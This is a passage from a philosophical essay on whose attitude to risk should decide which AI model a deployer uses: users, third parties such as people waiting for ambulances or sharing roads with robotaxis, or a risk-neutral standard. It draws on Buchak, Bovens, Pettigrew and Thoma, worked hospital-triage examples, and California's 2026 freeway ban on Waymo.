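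Offering a choice is more expensive, because the hospital must pay for two models, test both and train staff to work with both. It doesn't need to offer every model, though. It could leave out Model C, which scores 72 in 98% of cases and 0 otherwise, because no risk-averse user would rank it first. To prefer C to A, a user would have to give a 98% chance a weight of more than 0.972. Because her risk function is convex, she would then give a 90% chance a weight of more than 0.861, which is enough to make her prefer B to C.

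### Precedents in finance and medicine

Financial regulators already require firms to consider their clients' attitudes to risk. Under Article 25 of MiFID II, the European Union's 2014 directive on financial markets, a firm giving investment advice must find out the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses, and recommend products that fit both. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, adopted in 2019, requires brokers to consider a retail customer's investment profile, including risk tolerance, when making a recommendation.

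These rules do not let advisers simply apply their own attitude to risk. But the European rule also limits deference to the client, because a client who is eager to gamble may be unable to afford the loss. A hospital could adopt a similar limit by letting patients choose a riskier model only if someone could help them when it failed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used evidence about patients' preferences to help decide which medical devices to approve. In January 2015 it approved the Maestro system, an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals in the nerve between the brain and the stomach. In the main trial, patients with an active device lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight in a year than the control group, short of the trial's 10-point target. The FDA's advisers nevertheless judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for suitable patients.

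The FDA also considered a survey it had sponsored, in which 540 American adults with obesity chose between hypothetical devices with different benefits and risks. Researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight loss people would want in return for a given risk of death. A relatively risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% risk of dying in return for losing about 10% of their body weight for five years. The FDA concluded that some patients would accept the Maestro's risks for the weight loss it offered.

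Approval added an option for those who wanted the device without imposing it on anyone who found it too risky, much as a hospital would by offering Model B alongside Model A. The survey is weaker evidence about risk attitudes in the strict sense. Someone who accepts a small risk of death to lose weight may be risk-neutral and care a great deal about her weight, and her survey choices don't show whether this or a tolerance for risk explains her decision. "Risk tolerance" in the financial rules is ambiguous in the same way. The ambiguity may not matter for a regulator, because deferring to patients about both outcomes and risks leads to the same decision under either explanation.

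### Whether a user's attitude can be measured

To apply the rule for Models A and B, a hospital has to find out whether each user is above or below 1.46. Economists often measure risk attitudes with a price list, such as the one by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce. In each row, the participant chooses between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both lotteries and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. More risk-averse participants switch to the riskier lottery later.

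If she values every dollar equally and her risk function is pᵏ, she prefers the riskier lottery when pᵏ is above 0.448. The row where she switches therefore gives a range for k.

| First row where she takes the riskier lottery | Chance of the higher prize | Her k | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.88 to 1.16 | B |
| 6 | 60% | 1.16 to 1.57 | Unclear |
| 7 | 70% | 1.57 to 2.25 | A |
| 8 | 80% | 2.25 to 3.60 | A |

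A finer list would settle the sixth row, but hypothetical answers may not be worth refining. Holt and Laury found that people were more risk-averse when choosing for real money than when the choice was hypothetical. Raising the stakes made them more cautious with real money but not in hypothetical choices. People seem to underestimate how strongly they will avoid risk when something important depends on it, so a hospital using a hypothetical list could give Model B to patients who would reject it if the choice were real.

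Other lottery questions are simpler but no more dependable. Researchers can ask people to choose between two random lotteries. Each choice is easy to understand, but estimating an attitude takes many such choices and a statistical model. The economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked people to imagine winning 100,000 euros and then being offered an investment that was equally likely to double or halve. They could invest any multiple of 20,000 euros. Someone who valued every euro equally and had the risk function pᵏ would invest everything if k was below about 1.58 and nothing if it was higher. The choice to invest 40,000 euros must therefore also reflect something else, perhaps that extra money matters less to the person as she gets richer.

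These methods also give conflicting results. In a review that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, Holt and Laury found that even the ranking of participants from most to least risk-averse changed with the method. A hospital that switched questionnaires might therefore move some patients from one model to the other even though their attitudes hadn't changed.

Asking people how willing they are to take risks is a surprisingly good way to measure their risk attitude. Dohmen and colleagues put this question to about 22,000 Germans, who answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real money. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend using such answers to sort users into broad classes. Their example is an assistant that gets people to the airport six hours before an international flight if they answer 0 or 1, three hours before if they answer 4 to 6, and one hour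 before if they answer 9 or 10.

Observing what people do avoids the problem of hypothetical choices and doesn't rely on memory. An investment assistant could learn from years of a client's trades. A triage service would have much less evidence, since most patients have made few comparable decisions, and it wouldn't know which alternatives they had considered. Behaviour also shows the attitude a person acts on, whereas Makins wants doctors to follow the attitude the patient endorses. The habitual gambler's record would look like a strong preference for Model B. Asking him directly would at least let him say that he would like to be more careful.

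Risk attitudes also vary between areas of life. Dohmen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.5 between people's answers about areas such as health, driving and money. A single underlying trait could account for about 60% of the variation, so a general question would miss a good deal. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings*, a questionnaire study, found that people generally tolerated less risk in decisions about health than about money. It also found that patients, carers and staff could discuss risk meaningfully in a structured way.

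Instead of estimating k from imaginary lotteries, a hospital could describe the two models' results to patients when they register and let them choose. Patients would be making a real choice about their health, and the hospital would need to know only which model each patient prefers, not her exact risk function. Some patients would choose wrongly, but those near the dividing line would lose little, as the figures for k = 1.4 and k = 1.5 show. Patients with strong risk attitudes who misunderstood the question could lose more. If developers can train a single model to follow a risk setting reliably, it could replace the two.

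### Where the user's consent runs out

All the scores for Models A and B describe results for the user. When a cautious investor picks a conservative fund or a patient accepts an implant, most of the possible loss is also their own, so it seems right to let their attitudes govern. The man with the chest pain can likewise accept a 10% chance of bad advice if only he would suffer from it.

But suppose Model B sometimes fails by sending an ambulance to a user who doesn't need one. He may have understood and accepted that risk, and he may lose only an afternoon. Meanwhile, a woman who has collapsed waits longer for an ambulance. Neither autonomy nor liberal neutrality gives him the authority to accept that risk for her, and his willingness to take it is not evidence that it is good for her.

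## The case for the risk attitude of third parties

A woman who waits longer for an ambulance because of a hospital's model did not choose the model or ask it for advice, yet her longer wait results from a gamble taken for other people's benefit. A deployer can decline to use a model and a user can ignore its advice, but a third party can do neither and usually gets only a small share of the benefits. It therefore seems that the choice of model should be one that third parties could not reasonably reject as too risky.

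In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) analyse her position by distinguishing who decides on a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. They call the relationship a negative externality when one party both decides and benefits while another is exposed, as with the company that chose the bold model.

Douglas and colleagues also draw on the idea of domination, which in republican political theory means having power over others that no effective rules constrain. One of their examples is a robotaxi service. Passengers choose to ride and the company answers to them, but pedestrians and other drivers can't keep the cars off their roads, short of campaigning for a ban. Little besides traffic law limits how the company may expose them to risk. They argue that the company avoids dominating these people only if it meets its duties to reduce the risks, explain its decisions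 afterwards, and accept blame for failing to guard against foreseeable harm.

These duties give third parties a claim on the deployer, but they don't determine how much weight third parties' worst outcomes should get. A hospital could manage the ambulance risk carefully, publish its reasons and still aim only to minimise average harm. Lara Buchak's work provides a way to decide how much weight the worst outcomes should get.

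### The Risk Principle

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) sets out what she calls the Risk Principle: when choosing for another person, we should use that person's risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume they have the most risk-averse attitude within reason.

The argument is based on what the person a decision-maker is choosing for could fairly complain about. The decision-maker is justified in choosing an option if no reasonable person would reject it as too risky. If a reasonable person could reject it, she needs to know that the person she is choosing for would not. If things then go badly, that person can't fairly object that they would have given the bad outcome more weight, because either no reasonable person would have done so or the decision-maker used that person's own weighting.

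"Reasonable" is narrower than "rational" here. Mogensen explains that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger may be coherent but is not reasonable. He thinks the principle fits best with contractualism, the moral theory that people must be able to justify their actions to each person affected. A hospital that cared only about producing the best overall results would have no obvious reason to adopt the principle.

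Buchak contrasts risk with taste. If you are buying ice cream for a friend and don't know which flavour he likes, you may choose arbitrarily or on slight evidence. Choices about risk, however, have a default, and you need good evidence to depart from it. You are therefore freer to take risks for people you know than for strangers, and the third parties to a deployment are nearly always strangers.

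Buchak developed the argument for climate policy, where future people are the third parties. In her simplified example, drastic warming has a utility of −10,000 for future people and −1,000 for present people. An "industrious" policy carries a 5% chance of drastic warming, and everyone gets 500 if it doesn't happen. A precautionary policy cuts the chance to 1%, but everyone gets 0 if the warming doesn't happen.

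| Group and risk function | Industrious policy | Precautionary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Future people, risk-neutral | −25 | −100 |
| Future people, r(p) = p²·⁵ | −764 | −248 |
| Present people, risk-neutral | 425 | −10 |
| Present people, r(p) = p²·⁵ | 319 | −25 |

Risk-neutral future people would prefer the industrious policy, but very cautious ones would strongly prefer precaution. Present people prefer the industrious policy whether they are risk-neutral or very cautious, because they have much less to lose. A deployer and its third parties could also disagree about a model because they have different amounts to lose, even if they had identical risk attitudes.

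Buchak argues that if the exposed group is at least as large as the other group and has more at stake, its preferences must count for at least as much. She doesn't claim that each exposed person has a veto. People who share the road with robotaxis probably meet both conditions. The people waiting behind a triage assistant's users may not have more at stake, because a user sent home with a heart attack usually has more to lose than someone whose wait gets longer.

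### Where reasonable caution ends

Buchak suggests that reasonable caution gives the worse half of outcomes at most about five times the weight of the better half. The better half has weight r(0.5) and the worse half has weight 1 − r(0.5), so at the limit 1 − r(0.5) = 5 × r(0.5), which gives r(0.5) = 1/6. She calls these numbers very speculative, but they roughly match the extra weight that people gave to the worse-off half of patients in a study of hypothetical medical choices. In her view, caring only about the worst outcome exceeds the limit because it gives no weight to the chance of something good.

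The simplest function that meets the limit multiplies every probability in the worse half of outcomes by 5/3 and every probability in the better half by 1/3. A model's score is then 5/6 of its average in the worse half plus 1/6 of its average in the better half. Model A still scores 70. Model B averages 66 in the worse half and 80 in the better half, so it scores 5/6 × 66 + 1/6 × 80 = 68.3. Model C averages 69.12 in the worse half and 72 in the better half, so it scores 5/6 × 69.12 + 1/6 × 72 = 69.6.

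Other functions give the two halves the same or nearly the same weights but spread the weight differently within the worse half.

| Risk function | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/3 on the worse half, 1/3 on the better half | 70 | 68.3 | 69.6 | A, C, B |
| r(p) = p²·⁵ | 70 | 63.8 | 68.5 | A, C, B |
| One-third expected utility, two-thirds worst case | 70 | 31.0 | 23.5 | A, B, C |

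Like the earlier risk-averse measures, these functions all rank A first but order B and C differently, so the limit on the two halves doesn't settle the choice between B and C. Under Buchak's formal definition, which is stricter, the default gives every share of the best outcomes, not just the best half, the lowest weight that any reasonable person would give it. Nobody has worked out what those weights are. The last function in the table gives two-thirds of the weight to the worst case however unlikely it is, which Buchak might well consider unreasonable.

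These details matter to third parties because the harms they face are often rare. Under the first function, a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases gets a weight of only 5/3 of its probability. A deployer who used this function would be much less cautious about rare disasters than the phrase "most risk-averse" suggests.

### From risk to fair shares

The principle treats too much risk and too much caution differently. Someone who ends up badly off can fault the decision-maker for not protecting her, but someone who ends up well off can't fault the decision-maker for failing to make her even better off. Buchak concedes that she doesn't know why, and that decision theory doesn't obviously suggest this asymmetry. She relies on the asymmetry's fit with ordinary practice, as in her case of the driver with broken seatbelts.

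Her later work offers a possible explanation. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Buchak has come to treat choosing under risk for another person as a problem of fair distribution among that person's possible future selves. If fairness gives priority to people who are worse off, it may also give priority to the futures in which a person is worse off. In a July 2026 talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among many. Her abstract describes a general schema for such choices, covering both known and unknown risk attitudes, and mentions several ways of filling it in, including one she prefers, but doesn't specify them.

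If 100 people each face Model B's 10% chance of a bad result, about ten will get 10 and the other ninety will get 80. Someone who thinks those ten have a special claim to help has a reason to give extra weight to each person's 10% chance.

Thoma objects that if fairness among a person's possible selves justifies caution, it is unclear why the decision-maker should stop being cautious on learning that the person is happy to gamble. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, the philosopher Paul Weithman (2025) criticises a related argument by Buchak, in which people choose rules for their society without knowing who they will be. He argues that Buchak is wrong to have them reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

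The argument from fairness is stronger for third parties than for a single patient, because ten actual people get 10 and the gains of the other ninety do nothing for them. But priority for the worst off would favour Model A even if everyone were risk-neutral, or if the hospital knew in advance who the ten would be. So fairness is a reason to protect third parties that doesn't depend on their attitude to risk.

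### Choosing more cautiously for others

In *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, Luc Bovens (2014) defends caution even where the decision-maker knows which risks people would accept. He disagrees with the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who hold that a planner has strong reason to follow the preferences of people who are rational, well informed and concerned with their own interests. Bovens argues that someone who gambles for herself and loses can take responsibility for the result, but a good person finds it harder to get over having gambled with someone else's welfare and lost. He concludes that a planner may refuse a risk, even one she would take in the other person's place, because she can't let such an outcome happen while she is in charge.

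This caution is added to the person's own. Suppose a gamble gives someone an equal chance of 16 and 4, on a scale that already reflects her risk attitude, so that she would be just as happy with a guaranteed 10. Bovens's planner may value the gamble at 9 or, if the planner cares only about the worse result, at 4. Bovens says this caution is permissible but not obligatory. A hospital may therefore choose Model A for third parties who would all have preferred B, but it may also choose B. Thoma asks why a decision-maker who is free to choose the risk attitude may depart from other people's preferences only by being more cautious.

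In a later paper, *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, Bovens discusses a study by Johnson and Rehavi, which found that obstetricians performed unplanned caesarean sections more often on mothers who were not doctors than on those who were. Bovens suggests that an obstetrician carries out the decision of a mother who is a doctor, but decides on behalf of other mothers and so avoids the riskier option of waiting for a vaginal birth. He acknowledges less flattering explanations, including higher fees for surgery and fear of lawsuits. He notes that the difference disappeared in hospitals that paid obstetricians a fixed salary, which is evidence for the fee explanation.

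Bovens's comparison of two health policies is more useful for thinking about third parties. Breast cancer screening in the United Kingdom reduces the share of women aged 50 to 70 who die of the disease from 2% to 1.5%, but another 1.5% have treatment they didn't need. Many women decline screening when they learn these figures, yet it saves about 1,300 lives a year. Bovens has some sympathy for intensive screening despite these women's preferences. He is less willing to override drinkers who oppose restrictions on alcohol, because drinkers have some control over their own risk while breast cancer is largely a matter of luck. By that standard, the woman waiting for an ambulance has a strong claim to protection, since she can't affect the model's mistakes.

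### Robotaxis and the freeway ban

Driverless cars share the road with many people who never chose to ride in them. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

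On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) describes two recent incidents. Three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department said that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions.

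The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the company's second halt of the year over freeway safety (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

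Waymo's figure and the ban are compatible. The 82% is an average over all the driving that Waymo analysed, but the department was concerned about one kind of place, where the people at risk include road crews and police officers on foot. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, illustrates the general point with dog walking. National statistics might show one serious accident per million hours of dog walking, but someone who owns a pit bull called Faustus knows that this figure isn't specific to Faustus. A conscientious regulator would not assume that an average over hundreds of millions of miles describes a freeway construction zone at night.

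The absence of injuries doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Douglas and colleagues observe, driving recklessly without hitting anyone may still be a wrong. In their terms, the department is an adjudicator, since it decides on a risk that it neither profits from nor bears. By limiting what the company may do, it also makes the company's power over other road users less arbitrary. But the department need not have been risk-averse, since a risk-neutral regulator would also have imposed the ban if it expected these incursions to cause more harm than human drivers would cause in the same places.

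### What people want when they ask for more safety

Surveys suggest that many people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Respondents found self-driving cars as tolerable as human-driven cars only if they were four to five times as safe. Half hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. An 82% reduction in injury crashes, or about 5.6 times fewer, would meet the first standard, if injury crashes are the right measure, but fall far short of the second.

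The risk attitude of third parties explains little of these answers. A pedestrian who cares only about whether a car injures her faces just two possible results, as with tests marked right or wrong, so she should prefer the kind of car that injures her less often, whatever her risk attitude. Caution can make her more demanding if she is weighing a small risk against a guaranteed convenience. With the 5/3 weighting, she would then accept only three-fifths of the risk that a risk-neutral person would, so she would want cars to be 1.67 times as safe, rather than four or a hundred times.

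Risk attitudes could matter more to a city that cares about total crashes, because many cars running the same software can fail together. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 injury crashes a year on certain roads. A driverless fleet would normally cause 18, but has a 5% chance of a shared fault that causes 1,200. The fleet's average is 0.95 × 18 + 0.05 × 1,200 = 77.1 crashes, so a risk-neutral city would choose it. With the 5/3 weighting, the bad year gets a weight of 1/12, and the fleet scores 1/12 × 1,200 + 11/12 × 18 = 116.5, which is worse than the human drivers' 100. A very cautious city would therefore keep its human drivers, even though each pedestrian would have a lower chance of injury with the fleet.

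Distrust of the figures more likely explains much of the demand. A company benefits from favourable comparisons with human drivers, and the software may change after the study ends. Someone who suspects that the true risk is several times the published one will ask for a large margin without being risk-averse. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) report three studies with 4,566 participants and point to two further causes: people tend to be averse to relying on algorithms, and many think they drive better than average. A driver who believes she is twice as safe as the average motorist will want a car that is more than twice as safe before she lets it drive. The participants answered as potential users, so their answers are a poor guide to what pedestrians want.

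People may also think that a death caused by a company's software is worse than one caused by a careless driver. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) describes experiments in which participants judged crashes more harshly when automation caused them than when a human driver did. If such a difference is justified, a regulator should include it in the value it assigns to outcomes, not in its risk attitude.

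A survey could isolate respondents' risk attitude by describing two driverless fleets that injure the same number of people on average, one with a steady number each year and the other with usually fewer but occasionally far more. Software would be responsible for the injuries in both fleets, so blame could not explain a preference for the steady one. Distrust would also matter less if respondents believed both sets of figures equally.

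### Who loses from caution

The most cautious model can leave most third parties worse off. Suppose Models A and B affect 1,000 people who never use them, with the same scores as before. Choosing A over B gives about 100 people 70 instead of 10, but it gives the other 900 people 70 instead of 80. The 100 gain 6,000 points in total, and the 900 lose 9,000. Buchak says her default is far more risk-averse than most people are, so many of the 1,000 might have accepted the gamble if the hospital had asked.

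The bolder option can also help third parties directly. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers on a given road, keeping them off it means that human drivers will injure some pedestrians whom robotaxis would not have injured. These pedestrians have no way of knowing that, whereas someone injured by a robotaxi can sue the company and appear on the news. A principle based on reasonable complaints must somehow count these pedestrians' complaints too, or it will favour the victims who are easiest to identify.

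It also isn't always clear which model is cautious. A triage assistant that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital is cautious for its users, but for a woman in the hospital queue who is bleeding internally, the most risk-averse choice may be an assistant that raises fewer false alarms. So giving priority to third parties isn't the same as choosing the model a nervous user would want, and different third parties may want different models.

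A further doubt concerns people who are already badly off. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma cites Hecht's argument that a decision-maker may take a bold risk for someone if it might lift her to a minimally decent life. A clinic with no doctor at night might reasonably accept a model that occasionally fails badly if people nearby would otherwise get no care. Thoma also cites Jonker, who concludes instead that people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution when their risk attitudes are unknown. Both positions are plausible, and which is better may depend on whether the safe option leaves people with enough for a minimally decent life.

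The argument from lack of choice would also rule out too much if it required every exposed person to agree. Burri notes that people often impose small risks of serious harm on others for trivial benefits, by driving, hosting a barbecue or walking a dog. Nobody could do these things if a single bystander's refusal were enough to stop them. Buchak's limit on reasonable caution excludes some refusals, but people within the limit can still disagree.

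That leaves the third parties whom nobody can ask. Buchak allows a small group to speak for a larger one if the larger group has authorised it or if the small group is a representative sample. Future people can't authorise anyone or be sampled. She sees no good reason to assume that their risk attitudes resemble ours, so she falls back on the cautious default. Most of a hospital's third parties can still be sampled. The hospital can't predict which local resident will need an ambulance next March, but it could describe the models to a random sample of residents now and ask which one they would accept.

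Buchak isn't sure whether facts about a group justify taking a risk for one of its members. If they do, the hospital could use a good survey to replace the default with residents' actual risk attitudes, which are probably less cautious. Thoma cites a similar proposal by Scharding, that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average risk attitude would accept it. If facts about the group aren't enough, the hospital must treat each resident as a stranger, and the default stands even if nine out of ten residents would have chosen Model B.

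## The case for risk neutrality, whoever chooses

Deployers, users and third parties have competing claims only if more than one risk attitude is reasonable. If everyone who chooses between models ought to be risk-neutral, a hospital should take Model B, which averages 73, over Model A, which always scores 70, without asking whose attitude counts. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that defenders of expected utility usually argue either from axioms that any rational person's preferences should satisfy or from the long-run benefits of following the rule. The long run matters more for an AI model than for most human decisions, because one choice of model can settle thousands of cases.

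### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known axioms in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four. Completeness requires that a chooser can compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z. Continuity requires that if Y falls between X and Z in her ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y. The fourth axiom is independence. Anyone who satisfies all four ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.

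Independence is the axiom that risk-weighted expected utility violates. It holds that a chooser likes X at least as much as Y if and only if, for any probability p above zero and any third gamble Z, she likes "X with probability p, otherwise Z" at least as much as "Y with probability p, otherwise Z". Because both mixtures include Z with the same probability, Z should not affect which one she prefers.

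Models A and B show why this is hard to reject. A hospital with the risk function r(p) = p² prefers A to B, by 70 to 66.7. Suppose it now uses B for everyone and considers tossing a coin for each patient to decide whether to switch them to A. By independence, this must be an improvement, since each patient gets a half chance of the better model and otherwise stays with B. But each patient would then have a 5% chance of 10, a 50% chance of 70 and a 45% chance of 80, which the hospital's rule scores at 10 + 0.95² × 60 + 0.45² × 10 = 66.2. That is lower than B's 66.7, so by its own rule the hospital would make things worse by giving patients a chance of the model it prefers.

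In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to objections of this kind that the value of a gamble depends on features of the whole, so its parts have no fixed value of their own. A is attractive because it guarantees 70, and a patient who might still get B doesn't have that guarantee. Anyone who insists that a half chance of A must have a fixed value is assuming what Buchak denies.

The common Allais choices violate independence too, but their popularity doesn't refute the axiom, because the theory concerns how people should choose.

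Even if rationality requires independence, that doesn't establish risk neutrality. The theorem shows only that some utility function fits the chooser's preferences, and that function need not be the hospital's rating from 0 to 100. A hospital that maximises the average square root of the rating satisfies all four axioms and narrowly prefers A. Thoma distinguishes a formal understanding of utility, as whatever numbers represent a person's preferences, from a substantive one, as a measure of how valuable each result is. Maximising expected utility rules out caution about value itself only on the substantive understanding. The axioms don't determine which understanding is right, so the case for risk neutrality needs a further argument.

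### Whether cautious choosers end up worse off

Some critics argue that people who violate independence can harm themselves by their own standards. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that, over a series of choices, anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will either be inconsistent or care about something besides consequences. Buchak discusses an example from the philosopher R. A. Briggs in which a cautious chooser turns down free information.

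Models D and E from the Allais choices illustrate this. They differ in only eleven cases out of 100. D scores 70 in every case, while E scores 100 in ten of those eleven and 0 in the other. With r(p) = p², the hospital values D at 70 and E at 68.9, so it prefers D. Now a vendor offers a free test that flags the eleven cases where the models differ, and will add a point to every result if the hospital accepts the test.

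Once the test has flagged a case, E has ten chances in eleven of scoring 100. Before the extra point, the hospital values that at (10/11)² × 100 = 82.6, which is more than D's 70, so it will switch to E for flagged cases. In the other 89 cases the models give the same result. Accepting the test therefore amounts to choosing E with a point added, which the hospital values at 69.9. A hospital that foresees this will refuse the test and keep D at 70, even though it could have accepted the test, used D throughout and scored 71 in every case. A risk-neutral hospital avoids this problem because it prefers E both before and after the test.

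Buchak answers that it depends on what a chooser can control. A "resolute" chooser makes a plan and sticks to it, so she accepts the test, keeps D and gets 71. A "sophisticated" chooser treats her future choices as facts to predict, much as she would another person's. The plan that yields 71 isn't available to her, because she can't now make her later self keep to it. Buchak compares her to two people whose individually sensible choices leave both worse off, which is unfortunate but makes neither irrational. Buchak agrees that a "naive" chooser, who accepts the test intending to keep D and then switches, is irrational.

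Buchak admits that someone who accepts her theory can't also believe both that sophisticated choice is right and that rationality governs a person's choices taken together over time.

A hospital can often be resolute by writing its choice of model into a policy that binds its staff. But under that policy, a doctor with a flagged patient would have to use D even though E now ranks far higher on the hospital's own risk function. Unlike a risk-neutral hospital, a cautious one has to either accept this kind of conflict or give up the free point.

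### Pettigrew's attempt to fit caution into expected utility

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) defends the orthodox theory by arguing that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. An earlier blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), sets out the method, which assigns utility to a result together with the option that produced it. So 80 from Model B can have a different utility from a guaranteed 80. The result's new utility is its old utility multiplied by its weight in Buchak's formula and divided by its probability.

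With r(p) = p², Model B's bad result has a weight of 0.19 and a probability of 0.1, so its utility rises from 10 to 19. Its good result has a weight of 0.81 and a probability of 0.9, so its utility falls from 80 to 72. The ordinary expected utility is 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 72 = 66.7, which matches Buchak's figure. The same calculation reproduces her scores for every other model.

Pettigrew argues that people do care how results come about. He cites Bernard Williams's view that someone may reasonably think a death worse if she causes it than if another person does. If actions can affect the value of a death, he sees no reason why the riskiness of an option can't affect the value of a prize.

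Buchak concedes that this answers an objection in her book, where she doubted that anyone could redescribe the outcomes consistently. But she points out that the new utilities don't put results in a stable order. Utility scales have no natural zero, so adding 70 to every rating should change nothing. Model B's results then become 80 and 150, and Pettigrew's method turns them into 152 and 135. The disaster now ranks above the good result, although the hospital's preferences between models haven't changed. Buchak concludes that the method combines two separate attitudes into one number that matches nothing recognisable in the person's preferences.

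This dispute matters less to the choice of a model than one might expect. If Pettigrew is right, a hospital that prefers A to B is already maximising expected utility. His method defends expected utility theory by permitting the caution that an argument for risk neutrality has to exclude.

In another argument, Pettigrew treats the value a person gives an option as an estimate of how well it will turn out. Buchak illustrates this with two bets on a fair coin, one paying 100 on heads and the other 100 on tails. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50, and someone with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors total 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. Buchak replies that a decision rule has to rank options, not forecast results, and that a cautious person minds some errors more than others. But she accepts that the scores in her theory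 are not accurate estimates. A hospital could keep two figures for Model B, using 66.7 to choose between models and 73 to plan its staffing.

### Thoma's moral proxy argument

The long-run argument is stronger. Thoma starts from the idea that an AI agent that can't itself bear moral responsibility acts as a "moral proxy" for people. It might stand in for "low-level" agents, such as the owner of a self-driving car, who would otherwise face the decisions one at a time, or for "high-level" agents, such as designers and regulators, who can settle many decisions at once. She calls the question of which group it should stand in for the "moral proxy problem", and argues that the answer determines whether the AI agent should be risk-neutral.

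In her first case, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it has a 50% chance of saving three people, and otherwise it will save nobody. Every life counts equally, so a risk-neutral centre chooses Accident 2, where it expects to save 1.5 people. Thoma thinks many people would choose Accident 1 and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. She adds that a risk-neutral centre must choose Accident 2 even if the chance of saving three were only 34%.

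Suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices with a single rule. Always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people, while always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the second rule saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5%, and it is in fact about 0.04%. She considers it unreasonable for the designer to choose the safe option, Accident 1.

In her second case, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would cause 300 deaths on average and changing lanes would cause 200. Staying in lane would almost certainly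 cause more than 250 deaths, while changing lanes has about a 0.7% chance of doing so.

The two cases depend on different kinds of caution. In the rescue case, r(p) = p² is enough to make someone prefer the certain rescue, since 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 is less than 1. In the lane case, the same person would change lanes, and someone with r(p) = pᵏ would stay in lane only if k were above about 480. But someone who followed expected utility except for giving 0.2% of the weight to the worst possible result would also stay in lane. Thoma's intuition about the car therefore fits people who particularly dread the worst result better than people who are moderately cautious in general.

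A designer can reach Thoma's conclusion with the same attitude to risk as a user. If a designer with r(p) = p² applies that function to the total number of lives saved in 100 rescues, Accident 2 scores about 141 and Accident 1 scores 100. The designer is still risk-averse, but the total over so many rescues varies too little for risk aversion to outweigh Accident 2's higher average.

The number of cases needed depends on the size of that difference. With a 34% chance of saving three, Accident 2 saves 102 people on average over 100 rescues, but has about a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100. It would take about 33,500 rescues to reduce the chance of averaging less than one person saved per rescue to 0.5%. Models that a hospital is seriously comparing may also have similar averages, so a few hundred cases might not be enough to make the riskier model very likely to do better.

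### Why one framing must be chosen

Thoma argues that, in deciding how an AI agent should choose, we can't treat it as representing both its user and its designer, with the two sharing responsibility. The agent can face the rescue as a single decision or as one of a hundred, and the two framings call for different actions. Even people who want to compromise must first agree on which decision they are negotiating.

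She also distinguishes her cases from those where all users would benefit from a common rule. When a designer imposes risk neutrality on a cautious user's car, the possible results and their probabilities in the user's situation stay the same, but the car makes a choice the user would reject. Neither the user nor the designer is being inconsistent, because the user is judging one gamble and the designer is judging a hundred thousand.

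Thoma sees serious problems either way. If agents follow the low-level framing, the results across all cases will almost certainly be worse, and regulators will have to allow this. Designers will have to ignore the foreseeable total effect of what they build. It would also seem unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths if they had been told to judge each case from the user's point of view.

If agents follow the high-level framing, they will sometimes act against the considered judgment of the people they replace. Companies or governments will control decisions that individuals used to make for themselves. Users may have to live with a death that resulted from a choice they would never have made, and may feel responsible for it. Users may also no longer feel responsible when they should.

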